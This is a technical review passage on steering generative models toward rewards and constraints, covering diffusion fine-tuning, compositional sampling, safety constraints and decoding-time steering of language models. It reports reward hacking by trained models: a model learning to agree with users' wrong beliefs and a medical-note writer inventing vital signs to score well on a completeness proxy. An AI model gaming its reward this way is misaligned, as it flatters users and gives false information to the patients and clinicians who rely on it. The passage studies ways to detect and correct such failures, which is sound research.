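Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Explore or Converge?*, compared seven ways of fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 to raise its images' scores from an automatic rater of aesthetic quality. They stopped each method when the average score reached about 6.0, up from 5.5. FID, where lower is better, then ranged from 49 for their own method, SGPO, to 101 for one called TDPO. Variety, by a standard measure of visual difference between images, was 0.646 for the original model, 0.653 for SGPO and 0.517 for TDPO. Methods with nearly the same proxy reward can therefore do very different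 amounts of damage. The scores did differ slightly, with TDPO the highest at 6.07 and SGPO among the lowest at 5.97. But DPOK, which scored 5.96, still had an FID of 63.

SGPO changes the training objective over the course of denoising. In the earliest, noisiest steps, it rewards moving away from the starting noise. In the middle steps, it uses the aesthetic reward and encourages exploration, and in the last steps, it pulls the image towards the original model's output. Like Dandapanthula and Boffi's damping, SGPO holds back the reward while the final output is still uncertain, but it removes the reward at the end, when damping applies it at full strength. SGPO kept its advantage over other methods at higher aesthetic ratings, but some quality was lost once the rating passed about 7.

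Strong classifier-free guidance can also interfere with fine-tuning. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) found that larger guidance scales (γ) gave a higher reward at the start of training but slower and less stable gains afterwards. At γ = 10, the reward declined late in training. Plain conditioning (γ = 1) ended with the highest reward. The experiment measured only the reward, so it does not show which scale gives the best images.

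### Several rewards and early stopping

An output that exploits one reward may score badly on another. Liang and colleagues trained an image generator with GenEval as its only reward. GenEval checks whether the requested objects appear in the right number, colour and arrangement. The generator often drew the right objects with little or no background. When they added a reward based on human preferences, the generator still drew the right objects, and the scenes became richer.

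Adding rewards slows progress on each one. Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval alone raised its GenEval score from 0.20 to 0.98. The same number of iterations on GenEval, human preference and a measure of how well images match their prompts raised it to only 0.92. On the older Stable Diffusion 1.5, the corresponding scores were 0.64 and 0.50. Liang and colleagues report that shortcuts can still take over after enough training with several rewards, so they recommend stopping early as well. Using several rewards also would not prevent an exploit that works on all of them.

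The researchers found a KL penalty less useful than extra rewards. The penalty slowed reward growth, but at similar reward levels, runs with and without it produced images with similar faults. A penalty of this kind mainly gives a user more time to stop the run. These conclusions about reward hacking rest largely on the researchers' observations and example images, whereas the reward figures come from benchmarks.

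Early stopping takes little compute and applies to guidance, best-of-N and training. But the proxy reward keeps rising past the best point, so the user needs another measurement to know when to stop. HedgeTune uses true rewards, while Yan and colleagues tracked FID and variety, which indicate damage to the images but may not reflect other failures. Stopping early also leaves the proxy's errors in place. A better proxy would allow more optimization before the true reward falls.

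### Labelling what optimization will find

Researchers usually start checking a proxy by comparing it with human labels on outputs from the base model. If the proxy's worst errors occur on one output in 10,000, a few hundred labels will probably miss them, but optimization can make those outputs common. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) propose labeling outputs drawn from a different distribution, which they call the envelope.

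Every reward reasonably close to the current proxy would produce its own tilted distribution. The envelope gives each output a weight equal to the highest probability it has under any of these distributions, then rescales the weights to sum to one. An output that some plausible reward would make common therefore has a good chance of being labelled. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that no other labelling distribution has better worst-case coverage of the possible tilts. In practice, they optimize a model against the current proxy, sample from it, and accept the model's rarer outputs with higher probability. They then use the labels to correct the proxy before the final round of optimization.

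One test used trivia questions where the user had stated a wrong belief and the proxy rewarded agreement. The base model chose the wrong answer 3.1% of the time, and exponentially tilting it toward higher proxy reward raised this to 37.7%. After a correction based on 256 labeled draws from the base model, the error rate was still above 33%. With 256 labeled draws from the envelope instead, it fell to 2.1%. Collecting a label for every possible answer took about 450 draws from the envelope and more than 14,000 from the base model.

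A more realistic test had a language model write medical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The proxy judged how complete the notes were, which encouraged the model to invent vital signs such as blood pressure. The researchers corrected the proxy with only eight labelled notes from each distribution and then trained the model against the result:

| | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality, from 0 to 1 |
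|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Proxy corrected with base-model notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Proxy corrected with envelope notes | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The envelope mostly prevented harm in this test, since overall quality was only slightly higher than before training, although the completeness rating rose with both corrected proxies. A larger language model rated quality in place of physicians, so the result also depends on how closely its ratings match expert judgement.

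The practical version of envelope sampling requires a model already optimized against the flawed proxy, so the user must produce a badly behaved model before correcting it. The guarantee also assumes that the true reward is close to the proxy, and Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can usually verify this. If the proxy gives a very low rating to something users badly want, the model optimized against it may almost never produce that thing, and the labels would not reveal the mistake.

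## Adding up goals and constraints

A user often wants one plan to meet several objectives, such as getting a robot to the door, keeping it off the rug and saving its battery. Liang and colleagues trained their image generators on several rewards at once, which fixes the combination in advance. Diffusion models also let a user combine objectives during sampling by adding their scores.

### And

The mathematics comes from energy-based models, which describe a distribution by an energy E(x), the negative log-density up to a constant. Typical plans have low energy, and the score points downhill. Since p(x) is proportional to exp(−E(x)), adding energies multiplies densities:

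exp(−E₁(x) − E₂(x)) ∝ p₁(x) · p₂(x)

A plan is likely under the product only if neither distribution makes it very unlikely, so addition means "and".

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models*, apply this to conditions. Multiplying p(x | c₁) by p(x | c₂) would count the base distribution twice, so they divide out the extra copies:

p(x | c₁, …, cₙ) ∝ p(x) ∏ᵢ p(x | cᵢ)/p(x)

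The sampler then combines noise predictions:

ε̃ = ε(x, empty) + Σᵢ wᵢ [ε(x, cᵢ) − ε(x, empty)]

With one condition, this is classifier-free guidance, and wᵢ is the guidance scale.

The formula assumes that the conditions are independent once x is known. This always holds for yes-or-no conditions on a finished plan, because the plan determines whether it ends at the door and whether it crosses the rug. When the plan is still half-noised, both are uncertain, and they may be correlated if the quickest way to the door crosses the rug.

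### Or and not

*Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* (Du, Durkan and colleagues, 2023) uses a mixture for "or", which is the average of the densities. *Coupled Inference in Diffusion Models for Semantic Decomposition* (2026) describes the two operators the same way.

Sampling from a mixture alone is easy, since a program can pick one of the goals at random and plan for it. Combining a mixture with other constraints is harder, as in "the door or the window, and not the rug". The score of a mixture is an average of the component scores, weighted by how probable x is under each component. An ordinary diffusion model learns the scores but not the probabilities needed for the weights. Du and colleagues therefore train a network that outputs an energy, and differentiate that energy to get the score. The energies still omit the normalizing constants, which Du and colleagues assume are equal.

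For "not", Liu and colleagues divide by the density of the unwanted condition, which subtracts its score:

p(x | c₁, not c₂) ∝ p(x) · p(x | c₁)/p(x | c₂)

ε̃ = ε(x, empty) + w [ε(x, c₁) − ε(x, c₂)]

They always include a wanted condition c₁ because a negation alone can be ill-defined. An image that is "not dark" could be a bright scene or random noise. *CoInD* (2025) tests negation similarly, by requesting all but one of an image's attributes and negating the remaining one.

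Subtracting an unwanted condition can overshoot even when the formula also includes a wanted one. Suppose half of all drives end near −1 on the far wall and half near 1, with each group normally distributed with a variance of 1. For "near −1 and not near 1", the formula puts 98% of drives around −3 and 2% around −1.

Subtraction can also produce something that isn't a distribution. Du and colleagues divide by the unwanted density raised to a power, for which they use 0.5. Say the robot may stop anywhere in a broad region, described by a normal distribution with variance 4, but should avoid the middle, described by one with variance 1. The ratio is

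exp(−x²/8) / exp(−x²/4) = exp(x²/8)

This grows without limit away from the centre, so no constant can make the probabilities add up to one. The combined score is still defined everywhere, so the sampler runs without an error message and pushes plans outwards in its last steps.

### Why adding noised scores goes wrong

As with classifier-free guidance, the order of combining distributions and adding noise matters. Take two goals centred at −1 and 1, each a normal distribution with variance 1. The logarithm of their product is

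−(x + 1)²/2 − (x − 1)²/2 = −x² − 1

which describes a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/2. After noise of variance s, the variance should be 1/2 + s. Adding the scores of the two noised goals instead gives

−(x + 1)/(1 + s) − (x − 1)/(1 + s) = −2x/(1 + s)

which is the score of a normal distribution with variance (1 + s)/2. At s = 1, the correct variance is 1.5 and the implied one is 1. At high noise, the sampler pulls almost twice as hard as it should, and with n such goals almost n times as hard.

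When sampling starts from very strong noise and takes small steps, a stochastic sampler ends with a variance of 1/3 instead of 1/2, and a deterministic one ends with a variance close to zero. Liu and colleagues' formula for "and" avoids the largest errors because its weights on the scores add up to one, but errors remain at moderate noise levels.

### Correcting with Markov chains

Du and colleagues attribute poor results from combined diffusion models to the sampler rather than the model. The variance (1 + s)/2 is wrong for the noised product, but it reaches the correct value of 1/2 as s falls to zero. Their sampler therefore takes several Markov chain Monte Carlo steps at each noise level, so that samples settle into the distribution whose score it uses. It then lowers the noise and repeats.

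The simplest version uses Langevin steps. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gives samples momentum, which carries them further. With an energy network, the program can also accept or reject each proposed move according to its probability, which removes the error caused by finite step sizes.

On products of simple two-dimensional distributions, Langevin steps raised the average log-likelihood of the samples from −6.5 to 1.8. Using the same computation for finer denoising steps raised it only to −2.9. In a second test, on images of coloured shapes, the training labels gave the position of one object per image, and the researchers combined conditions to position up to five. The table shows how often a classifier judged every object to be in the right place when the researchers used an energy network.

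| Objects positioned | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 71.0% | 67.1% | 62.5% | 58.1% | 51.0% |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with accept/reject | 91.6% | 82.9% | 80.1% | 76.5% | 72.7% |

The improvement is about as large for one object, where there is nothing to combine, as for five, so much of it probably comes from correcting errors in the network or in the sampling steps. A result with classifier guidance on ImageNet supports this explanation. Adding scores is exact there if the networks are exact, yet Hamiltonian steps raised the share of images that a classifier assigned to the requested class from 19% to 90%.

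These samplers can take five times as long as ordinary ones, and an energy network doubles the memory and computation.

### Correcting with weighted particles

Skreta, Akhound-Sadegh and colleagues (2025), in *Feynman-Kac Correctors in Diffusion*, keep the added scores but run many samples, called particles, side by side. Each particle has a weight that corrects for the sampler's error. For a product of two distributions, the logarithm of the weight changes at each step by

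σ² (score₁ · score₂) dt

where σ is the strength of the fresh noise, dt is the step size and the dot is an inner product. The weight rises where the two scores point the same way and falls where they oppose each other. At intervals, the program copies particles with high weights and drops those with low ones.

In the two-goal example, the inner product is (x² − 1)/(1 + s)². Particles between the goals lose weight and particles outside them gain weight, which widens a distribution that would otherwise be too narrow. The correction is exact only with exact scores and infinitely many particles.

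Skreta and colleagues tested this by designing molecules to bind to two proteins at once, for 14 pairs of proteins. They rated each molecule by multiplying its two docking scores, which are computer estimates of binding, and higher ratings are better. Averaging the two models' scores, an existing method, gave a rating of 64.3. The plain product of the two models gave 69.0 without particle weights and 69.8 with them. The weights helped much more when the researchers squared the product to concentrate it, raising the rating from 68.1 to 75.5. Results varied widely between molecules, and diversity fell from 0.88 to 0.81.

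They also tried the method on classifier-free guidance with Stable Diffusion XL. On eight prompts for two objects in different colours, the GenEval score rose from 0.16 to 0.27. But the particles in each batch became nearly identical, so a batch of 64 produced only one usable image. The two methods also used different guidance scales.

### Combinations missing from training

*Is Conditional Generative Modeling all you need for Decision-Making?* tests whether Decision Diffuser can combine conditions it learned separately. It uses the formula for "and" without any of these corrections.

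In the simplest test, some training trajectories were labelled "ends within 1 unit of the centre" and others "ends at least 0.7 units from the centre". Decision Diffuser met each condition every time when given it alone, and met both 91.3% of the time when given them together. The combination of labels was new, but some training trajectories may already have satisfied both conditions. If endpoints were spread evenly over the circle of radius 1, about half of them would do so.

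The robot-arm test used 10,000 demonstrations, each labelled with one rule of the form "this block is higher than that one". Decision Diffuser had to arrange three blocks in a given order, which combines two rules. Combining rules did not lower its measured success rate, which was 60.3% for stacking and 67.2% for rearranging, compared with 58.0% and 62.7% for single rules.

Results for combined skills are harder to interpret. The researchers trained the model on separate demonstrations of a four-legged robot's gaits, then requested bounding and pacing together. The robot switched between the two, bounding 60.1% of the time and pacing 38.5% according to the paper's table, though the text reverses these figures. No stride can be a typical example of both gaits, so this is closer to alternating between the two requests than to satisfying both at once. The classifier that measured the gaits had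 no category for a blend, so it could not have detected one.

Reward guidance can also connect behaviours that are separate in the training data. The planner in *Flexible Locomotion Learning with Diffusion Model Predictive Control* trained on walks at two body heights but on no transitions between them. With a reward for a lower body height, a real robot lowered its body from 25 to 18 centimetres.

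### Weights as exchange rates

The locomotion planner combines rewards R₁, R₂, … and a set C of permitted plans in one target:

p(τ) · exp(λ Σᵢ αᵢRᵢ(τ)) · 1{τ ∈ C}

The last factor is 1 for permitted plans and 0 for the rest. The weights αᵢ determine how much of one goal offsets a loss in another. Suppose R₁ is the negative of travel time in seconds, with a weight of 1, and R₂ is the negative of battery charge used in percentage points, with a weight of 5. One point of charge is then worth five seconds. If two plans are equally common in the data, and one takes five seconds longer but uses one point less charge, they are equally likely under the target.

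The weights also determine how much a plan must improve on the objectives to offset being rare in the base distribution. With λ = 1, saving one second makes up for a plan being 2.7 times rarer. Doubling every weight keeps the trade-off between time and charge the same, but a smaller improvement in either then offsets the same rarity. Doubling only the weight on charge changes how charge trades off against both time and rarity. Measuring time in minutes without adjusting its weight would similarly change how time trades off against charge and rarity, and a learned reward may have no natural unit. Guided samplers do not draw exactly from the target distribution, so the trade-offs implied by the weights are only a starting point for tuning.

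A soft penalty makes violations rarer but never impossible, and a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh it. If the penalty for crossing the rug is two seconds and the route over it saves three, that route is e, or about 2.7, times as likely as an equally common route around it. Raising the penalty to ten seconds lowers the ratio to about one in 1,100.

### Hard constraints

The locomotion planner enforces C by projection. After each denoising step and reward gradient, it moves the plan to the nearest permitted one, for example by clipping joint angles to their limits. The finished plan is guaranteed to satisfy C, except possibly in its first state, which the program overwrites with the robot's actual state.

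Projection and conditioning on C give different distributions. Suppose the drivers pass the table's corner at 1.0 metre on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, and we add a rule that the robot must stay at least 1.1 metres away. Conditioning keeps only the drives that obey the rule, which average 1.23 metres. Projecting the finished plans would move 69% of them to exactly 1.1 metres. Projecting during sampling lets the diffusion model adjust the rest of the plan.

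In simulation, the planner's penalty for missing one set of joint targets was 0.484 with a single candidate plan and neither the reward gradient nor projection. The gradient lowered it to 0.296 and projection to 0.183. For energy use, the gradient worked better, with a penalty of 0.519 compared with 0.700 for projection, and choosing the highest-reward plan out of 100 as well lowered it to 0.482. Penalties stayed above zero even with projection because some limits lay outside the demonstrated behaviour. Projection guarantees that the plan meets the limits, but the robot may not be able to follow that plan.

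Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDiffuser*, use control barrier functions, a tool from control theory. A function b(x) is positive where a state is safe and negative where it is not, such as the robot's distance from the table minus 0.3 metres. At each denoising step, the program takes the change that the diffusion model proposes for a state and finds the closest change u that satisfies

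∇b(x) · u + kb(x) ≥ 0

for a positive constant k. If the state is unsafe, b must rise. If it is safe, b may fall, but more and more slowly as it nears zero. A violation therefore shrinks at least exponentially during denoising. With this linear rule, the bound approaches zero without reaching it, so a plan could end up very slightly unsafe.

A planned state can also get stuck against an obstacle early in sampling. Two variants of SafeDiffuser avoid this by relaxing the condition while the plan is noisy and enforcing it fully by the end. The table shows results in a maze with two added obstacles, one with a simple shape and one with a complex shape. A constraint value of zero or more is safe.

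| Method | Simple constraint | Complex constraint | Task score | Seconds per denoising step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser | −0.98 | −0.89 | 1.02 | 0.007 |
| Cutting states back to the limit | about 0 | −0.76 | 0.75 | 0.024 |
| Classifier guidance | −0.79 | −0.98 | 0.50 | 0.053 |
| SafeDiffuser, time-varying version | about 0 | about 0 | 0.81 | 0.107 |

Classifier guidance, the soft method, hardly improved safety and halved the task score, though scores varied widely between runs. SafeDiffuser kept violations below one millionth, but each step took about 15 times as long as Diffuser's.

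SafeDiffuser's guarantee applies to each planned state separately. Two successive states on opposite sides of a table both count as safe, even if the robot would have to drive through the table to get between them. Xiao and colleagues leave safety between states to a lower-level controller. Their method also needs a known, differentiable constraint.

In *D-SafeMPC*, Sayar, Daş and colleagues (2026) address the missing dynamics. They guide denoising with barrier functions and refine the trajectory at every step with a conventional model predictive controller. Applying the controller only to the finished plan can fail, because a poor starting trajectory may keep the controller from finding a safe solution. They report better safety and success rates than existing methods in four simulated robot-arm scenarios, and also tested the method on a real arm.

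### Goals that conflict

Soft goals always produce a compromise, even when none makes sense. If the goals are a door and a window, the robot heads for the wall between them. If the two goals in the earlier example move from −1 and 1 to −5 and 5, the product still has mean 0 and variance 1/2, although 0 is now five standard deviations from both goals. Before rescaling, the product's total probability falls from 0.10 to about 4 × 10⁻¹². That drop would be a clear warning, but the sampler never computes the total because scores do not depend on it.

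When no plan could satisfy all the conditions, Decision Diffuser produced incoherent behaviour rather than a midpoint between them. Hard constraints can make such a conflict easier to detect. If no permitted change exists at some step, SafeDiffuser's optimization problem has no solution, and the program can stop and report this.

Goals may also be compatible in principle but overlap only where there are no data. The network's scores there are guesses, and so are the actions that Decision Diffuser infers from successive states. Projection and barrier functions don't help, because a plan can satisfy every stated constraint and still require a movement the robot cannot make. A separate feasibility test such as SAGE's is better suited to catching these plans.

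## Steering language models during decoding

Steering a language model during decoding means changing the probabilities from which it draws the next token, because a word cannot be shifted slightly the way a diffusion planner shifts a plan. The desired attribute, such as a positive tone, usually belongs to the finished text, so the sampler has to score each token by what is likely to follow it.

### Forecasting the finished text

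For a wanted attribute a, Bayes' rule gives

P(next token | text so far, a) ∝ P(next token | text so far) · P(a | text so far + next token)

The first factor is the model's ordinary prediction. The second is the chance that the finished text will have the attribute if the model continues as usual.

Suppose a model is writing a hotel review and has reached "The hotel was". The user wants a positive review, and for simplicity there are only three possible next words:

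| Next word | Base probability | Chance that the finished review is positive | Correct steering | Steering with a full-text classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lovely | 30% | 90% | 56% | 87% |
| not | 50% | 40% | 42% | 10% |
| dirty | 20% | 5% | 2% | 3% |

The word "not" remains common under correct steering because many reviews continue with "not cheap but worth the money". A classifier trained only on complete reviews has no training examples that stop at "The hotel was not". It might classify the fragment as a complaint and give it a 6% chance of being positive, which produces the last column. The steered model would still write mostly positive reviews, but it would leave out most of those in which "not" comes next. ARGS, a 2024 method, can make this error because it rates partial texts with an ordinary reward model, trained on complete responses, and adds the rating to each candidate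 token's log-probability.

When forecasts are exact, each step multiplies a token's probability by the forecast after the token and divides it by the forecast before. Over a whole text, the intermediate forecasts cancel, and the sampler draws exactly from the distribution of texts with the attribute. Wrong forecasts don't cancel, so the 6% forecast for "not" lowers that word's probability and no later step makes up for it.

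In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) trained a classifier to make this forecast. They gave every prefix of a finished text the same label as the whole text. "The hotel was not" would then appear with both labels, and the classifier would learn the proportion of each. At run time, FUDGE applies the classifier to the model's 200 most likely next tokens.

One test of FUDGE was to complete rhyming couplets from Shakespeare's sonnets. The second line had to have ten syllables in the right metre, rhyme with the first and end a sentence. FUDGE used a separate classifier for each requirement and added their log-probabilities. It succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned model and 0% for the unsteered GPT-2. Shakespeare's own lines passed the automatic check only 45% of the time, which mostly reflects how narrow the check was. In one couplet, FUDGE had to rhyme with "fear". After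 seven syllables it could have written "clear", but it wrote "pretty" first, which put "clear" on the tenth syllable.

Looking ahead also helped models stay on topic. A baseline that only raised the probability of topic words at the next position often repeated those words. Its texts contained an average of 0.14 words from a separate list of related words, compared with 0.22 without steering and 0.59 with FUDGE.

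### Comparing conditional models

An ordinary classifier has to run once for every candidate token. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, avoided this with a small language model that takes a class label, such as "positive" or "negative", as part of its input. The program runs this model twice per step, once with each label, and gets both probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. If the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule then gives

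P(positive | text) = P(text | positive) / [P(text | positive) + P(text | negative)]

Comparing the two labels also cancels the biases they share. A model trained on film reviews favours words like "cinematic" under either label, so the ratio doesn't push a hotel review towards films. In practice, Krause and colleagues adjust the formula for text length, raise the result to a power above one and remove some low-rated tokens. With these changes, which they describe as heuristics that worked well, the output is not an exact conditional distribution.

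Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, use two fine-tuned models instead of one labelled model. (This Liu is not the one who worked on composing image conditions.) An expert learns from wanted text and an anti-expert from unwanted text. With P⁺ and P⁻ for their predictions, the next token comes from

P(token) · (P⁺(token) / P⁻(token))^α

rescaled to add up to one. Even with perfect experts and α = 1, this is stronger than conditioning. By Bayes' rule, P⁺/P⁻ is proportional to the odds that the finished text is positive, and not to the probability. For the hotel review the odds are 9 to 1 after "lovely" and 2 to 3 after "not", so "lovely" gets 89% and "not" gets 11%. Liu and colleagues used α = 2 to reduce toxicity and α = 3.2 to control sentiment. They first removed the tokens that the base model considered unlikely, so that a large ratio could not bring back an odd word.

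The detoxification experiments used GPT-2 Large and 10,000 harmless prompts, but only 1,000 for PPLM because it is slow. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a larger language model, and lower values usually mean more fluent text.

| Method | At least one toxic text in 25 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, unsteered | 52% | 25.5 |
| PPLM | 52% | 32.6 |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 36% | 31.2 |
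| GeDi | 22% | 60.0 |
| DExperts | 13% | 32.4 |

An automatic classifier measured toxicity here, but human raters also judged DExperts' output less toxic than the alternatives' more often than they judged it more toxic. Training the experts on about 650 toxic comments was enough to match GeDi. The method also reduced the toxic share from 52% to 11% on a version of GPT-3 that provided access to only the 100 most likely tokens at each step.

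Fine-tuning did better than DExperts in one difficult case, where the prompts led GPT-2 to write only negative continuations. The positive expert on its own wrote positive continuations 44% of the time, compared with 36% for DExperts. But the expert's text was less fluent, with a perplexity of 64 against 46.

### Gradients inside the network

PPLM, from Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, comes closest to the guidance term of a diffusion model. It leaves the words alone and shifts the numbers inside the network. A transformer stores arrays, called keys and values, through which earlier tokens influence later predictions. To choose each token, the program:

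1. runs the language model on the text so far and stores the keys and values,
2. uses a small attribute model to estimate how well the text meets the objective,
3. computes the gradient of that estimate and shifts the stored arrays a little in its direction,
4. repeats steps 2 and 3, usually three to ten times in total,
5. predicts the next token from the changed arrays.

The attribute model can be as simple as a list of topic words or a single layer with about 1,000 parameters. Following the gradient alone quickly produces adversarial output, as it does in classical planners with learned dynamics. Dathathri and colleagues therefore add a KL penalty to the update and blend the changed prediction with the original one.

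Computing gradients repeatedly makes PPLM slow. Krause and colleagues measured 3.1 seconds per token for PPLM with GPT-2 XL, compared with 0.095 for GeDi and 0.060 without steering. According to Yang and Klein, PPLM also steers only the next stretch of text toward the attribute, whereas FUDGE predicts whether the finished text will have it.

### Values in place of yes-or-no attributes

To raise a reward instead of meeting a yes-or-no condition, the sampler needs a forecast of the reward. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, define the value V of a partial text as the average reward of the responses that the base model would write from there. Their method, Controlled Decoding, samples each token with probability proportional to

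P(token) · exp(λV(text so far + token))

A network can learn V by predicting the final reward from every prefix, as FUDGE does with labels. It can also be trained by dynamic programming, so that its value for a prefix matches the average of its values after one more token. This second method can use texts from other sources.

Mudgal and colleagues prove that their formula solves a token-by-token version of the KL-penalized reward problem. The exponential tilt over whole texts instead requires the average of exp(λR) over possible endings. Diffuser's return predictor differs from the exact guidance in the same way. Suppose two next words are equally likely. One always leads to a reward of 1, and the other leads to a reward of 3 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. With λ = 2, the second word has a probability of 93% under the tilt but only 38% under Controlled Decoding, because its average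 reward is lower.

Adding a token to a text always produces the same longer text, so the dynamics are deterministic and control as inference is exact. The tilt would lead to reckless choices if the ending depended on luck, as it did for the robot on the waxed floor, but here the sampler chooses the later words and can steer them towards the better ending.

A separate value model makes it easy to change the objective. Mudgal and colleagues combined a reward for helpful and harmless answers with a penalty on length, without retraining anything. This kept answers from growing longer but made them somewhat less helpful and harmless. Their value models also worked with larger base models than the one used in training. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (2025) applies the idea to models that describe images. One reward model penalizes invented objects, the other rewards mentioning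 all the objects present, and the user sets their relative weight at run time.

### Correcting bad forecasts with many texts

FUDGE and Controlled Decoding write a single text and cannot undo an early mistake. Sequential Monte Carlo writes several texts in parallel and reallocates computation among them, like the weighted particles that Skreta and colleagues use for diffusion models. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) guides this process with learned forecasts called twist functions. The best twist for a partial text is the average of the factor that defines the target, taken over the base model's endings. For a yes-or-no attribute, this is the same forecast as in FUDGE, and for a tilt, it is the average of exp(λR).

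In the simplest version, the program repeats these steps:

1. extend each text by one token from the base model,
2. give each text a weight equal to its forecast after the token divided by its forecast before,
3. draw a new set of texts in proportion to the weights, so that some texts are copied and others disappear.

At the last token, the true factor for the finished text replaces the forecast.

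If sequential Monte Carlo starts with 100 copies of "The hotel was", on average 30 continue with "lovely", 50 with "not" and 20 with "dirty". The forecast before this word is 48%, so the weights are 1.9, 0.83 and 0.10, and the new set contains about 56, 42 and 2 copies. With the faulty forecast of 6% for "not", only about ten of the "not" texts survive. But if one of them continues "cheap but worth every penny" and its forecast jumps to 90%, it gets a weight of 15 and the program copies it many times. Sequential Monte Carlo can recover from a bad forecast as long as some of the affected texts survive. With eight texts instead of 100, it could easily lose all the affected ones.

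Zhao and colleagues train their twists to reduce this risk. They minimize the KL divergence averaged over texts from the target, which heavily penalizes a twist that rules out a promising beginning. They report that the method works for finding undesirable outputs of a model, writing reviews with a chosen sentiment and filling gaps in text.

In *Sampling for Quality*, Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues (2026) apply sequential Monte Carlo without any training. One version, which takes less compute, uses only the reward of the text so far. The other looks ahead to match the correct distribution over partial texts. They report significant gains on three 7-billion-parameter models.

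### Putting the target in the input

A language model can also take its objective as a conditioning signal, as Decision Transformer does. CTRL, a 2019 model with 1.6 billion parameters, was trained on texts that each began with one of about 50 control codes, which typically named the text's source, such as a type of review. The user chooses a code, and the model generates matching text without extra computation.

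A model learns to associate a label with whatever else accompanied it in the training data. Krause and colleagues asked models to continue the openings of book chapters in a positive or negative tone. CTRL, which had learned sentiment from Amazon reviews, struggled to control the tone. The labelled model behind GeDi had learned from film reviews, and when it generated text itself, it tended to turn the chapters into film reviews. When the same model only steered GPT-2 XL, the text had the right tone and still read like a book.

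Quark (2022) uses reward levels as labels. The model writes texts, a reward function ranks them, and the model then trains on each text with a token marking its reward level. To get high-reward text, the user supplies the token for the highest level. This is close to Srivastava and colleagues' upside-down reinforcement learning, in which the model also collects its own data. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak and colleagues add the labels during pretraining. The model learns from both good and bad passages, each labeled according to an automatic rating, and is asked for good text at run time.

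### Classifier-free guidance for text

Classifier-free guidance can strengthen a condition that a language model follows too weakly. Sanchez and colleagues (2023) brought it to ordinary language models by treating the prompt as the condition. The program runs the model with and without the prompt and samples the next token with probability proportional to

P(token | prompt, text so far)^γ · P(token | text so far)^(1−γ)

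As before, γ = 1 is plain conditioning. DExperts without an expert has the same form, with the anti-expert in place of the unprompted model.

Applying the exponent to each token gives a different result from applying it to whole texts. Suppose that half of all reviews are positive. Positive reviews read "not bad" or "simply superb", equally often, and negative ones always read "not good". The full text of a review determines whether it is positive, so applying the exponent to whole texts for the request "positive" gives half "not bad" and half "simply superb" at every γ above zero. But "not" begins 75% of all reviews and 50% of positive ones, while "simply" begins 25% and 50%. When the exponent is applied to each token at γ = 3, "not" has weight 0.5³/0.75² = 0.22 and "simply" has weight 0.5³/0.25² = 2, so the model writes "not bad" only 10% of the time.

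Masked diffusion models generate text in a different order, starting with every token hidden and revealing tokens at random positions. *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (He, Rojas and Tao, 2025) solves the guided process exactly for short texts, assuming perfect predictions. It shows that guidance produces the tilted distribution when the text has one token, but generally not when it has two.

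Their formula gives "not bad" a probability of 36% in the example at γ = 3. This is closer to the correct 50% because the sampler sometimes reveals the second word first, and "bad" is as distinctive of positive reviews in this collection as "superb". As γ grows, this probability falls towards a third under masked diffusion and towards zero under left-to-right generation.

He et al. also found that strong guidance makes the sampling process change very abruptly, so a sampler with a fixed number of steps becomes less accurate. Their theorems cover only one and two tokens, though they also ran a test with five.

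### Fine-tuning towards the same target

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the usual way to align a language model, would also produce the exponential tilt if optimized perfectly. Korbak, Perez and Buckley made this connection for language models in *RL with KL Penalties Is Better Viewed as Bayesian Inference* (2022), where the original model is the prior, the exponentiated reward serves as the evidence, and the ideal fine-tuned model is the posterior.

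Steering and fine-tuning can therefore have the same target distribution but miss it for different reasons. A fine-tuned model needs no forecast at run time, but it may not reach the target because its network is limited and its training imperfect. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning method, minimizes the KL divergence averaged over the model's own texts, which penalizes missing variety only lightly. In the hotel example, a fine-tuned model that never wrote "not" but otherwise matched the target would be only 0.54 nats away by this measure.

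Zhao and colleagues show how to measure such gaps. The KL divergence from a fine-tuned model to the target depends on the normalizing constant Z, which for a yes-or-no attribute is the base model's chance of producing text with that attribute (48% for a positive hotel review). On average, sequential Monte Carlo gives a lower bound on log Z, and also an upper bound if one exact sample from the target is available. When the two bounds are close, a researcher can tell how far the fine-tuned model is from the target.

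The two approaches also combine. A fine-tuned model can propose the tokens in sequential Monte Carlo, where the weights correct its remaining errors.

### Quality and cost

In 2023, Mudgal and colleagues compared steering, fine-tuning and best-of-N on small PaLM 2 models, measuring how much each method gained for a given KL divergence from the base model. When the reward was response length, token-by-token steering did better than direct preference optimization (DPO), a fine-tuning method. When the goal was helpful and harmless dialogue, steering offered little improvement over the other methods. One likely reason is that the value models' forecasts were weak. As classifiers of human preferences, these models were right about 63% of the time on test data, compared with 71% for the reward model.

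Choosing among short blocks of text worked much better than adjusting single tokens. For response length, choosing among six candidates per block matched best-of-50 over whole responses. For dialogue and summaries, choosing among blocks fell short of best-of-N. Steering a model fine-tuned with DPO worked about as well as steering alone with four times as many candidates.

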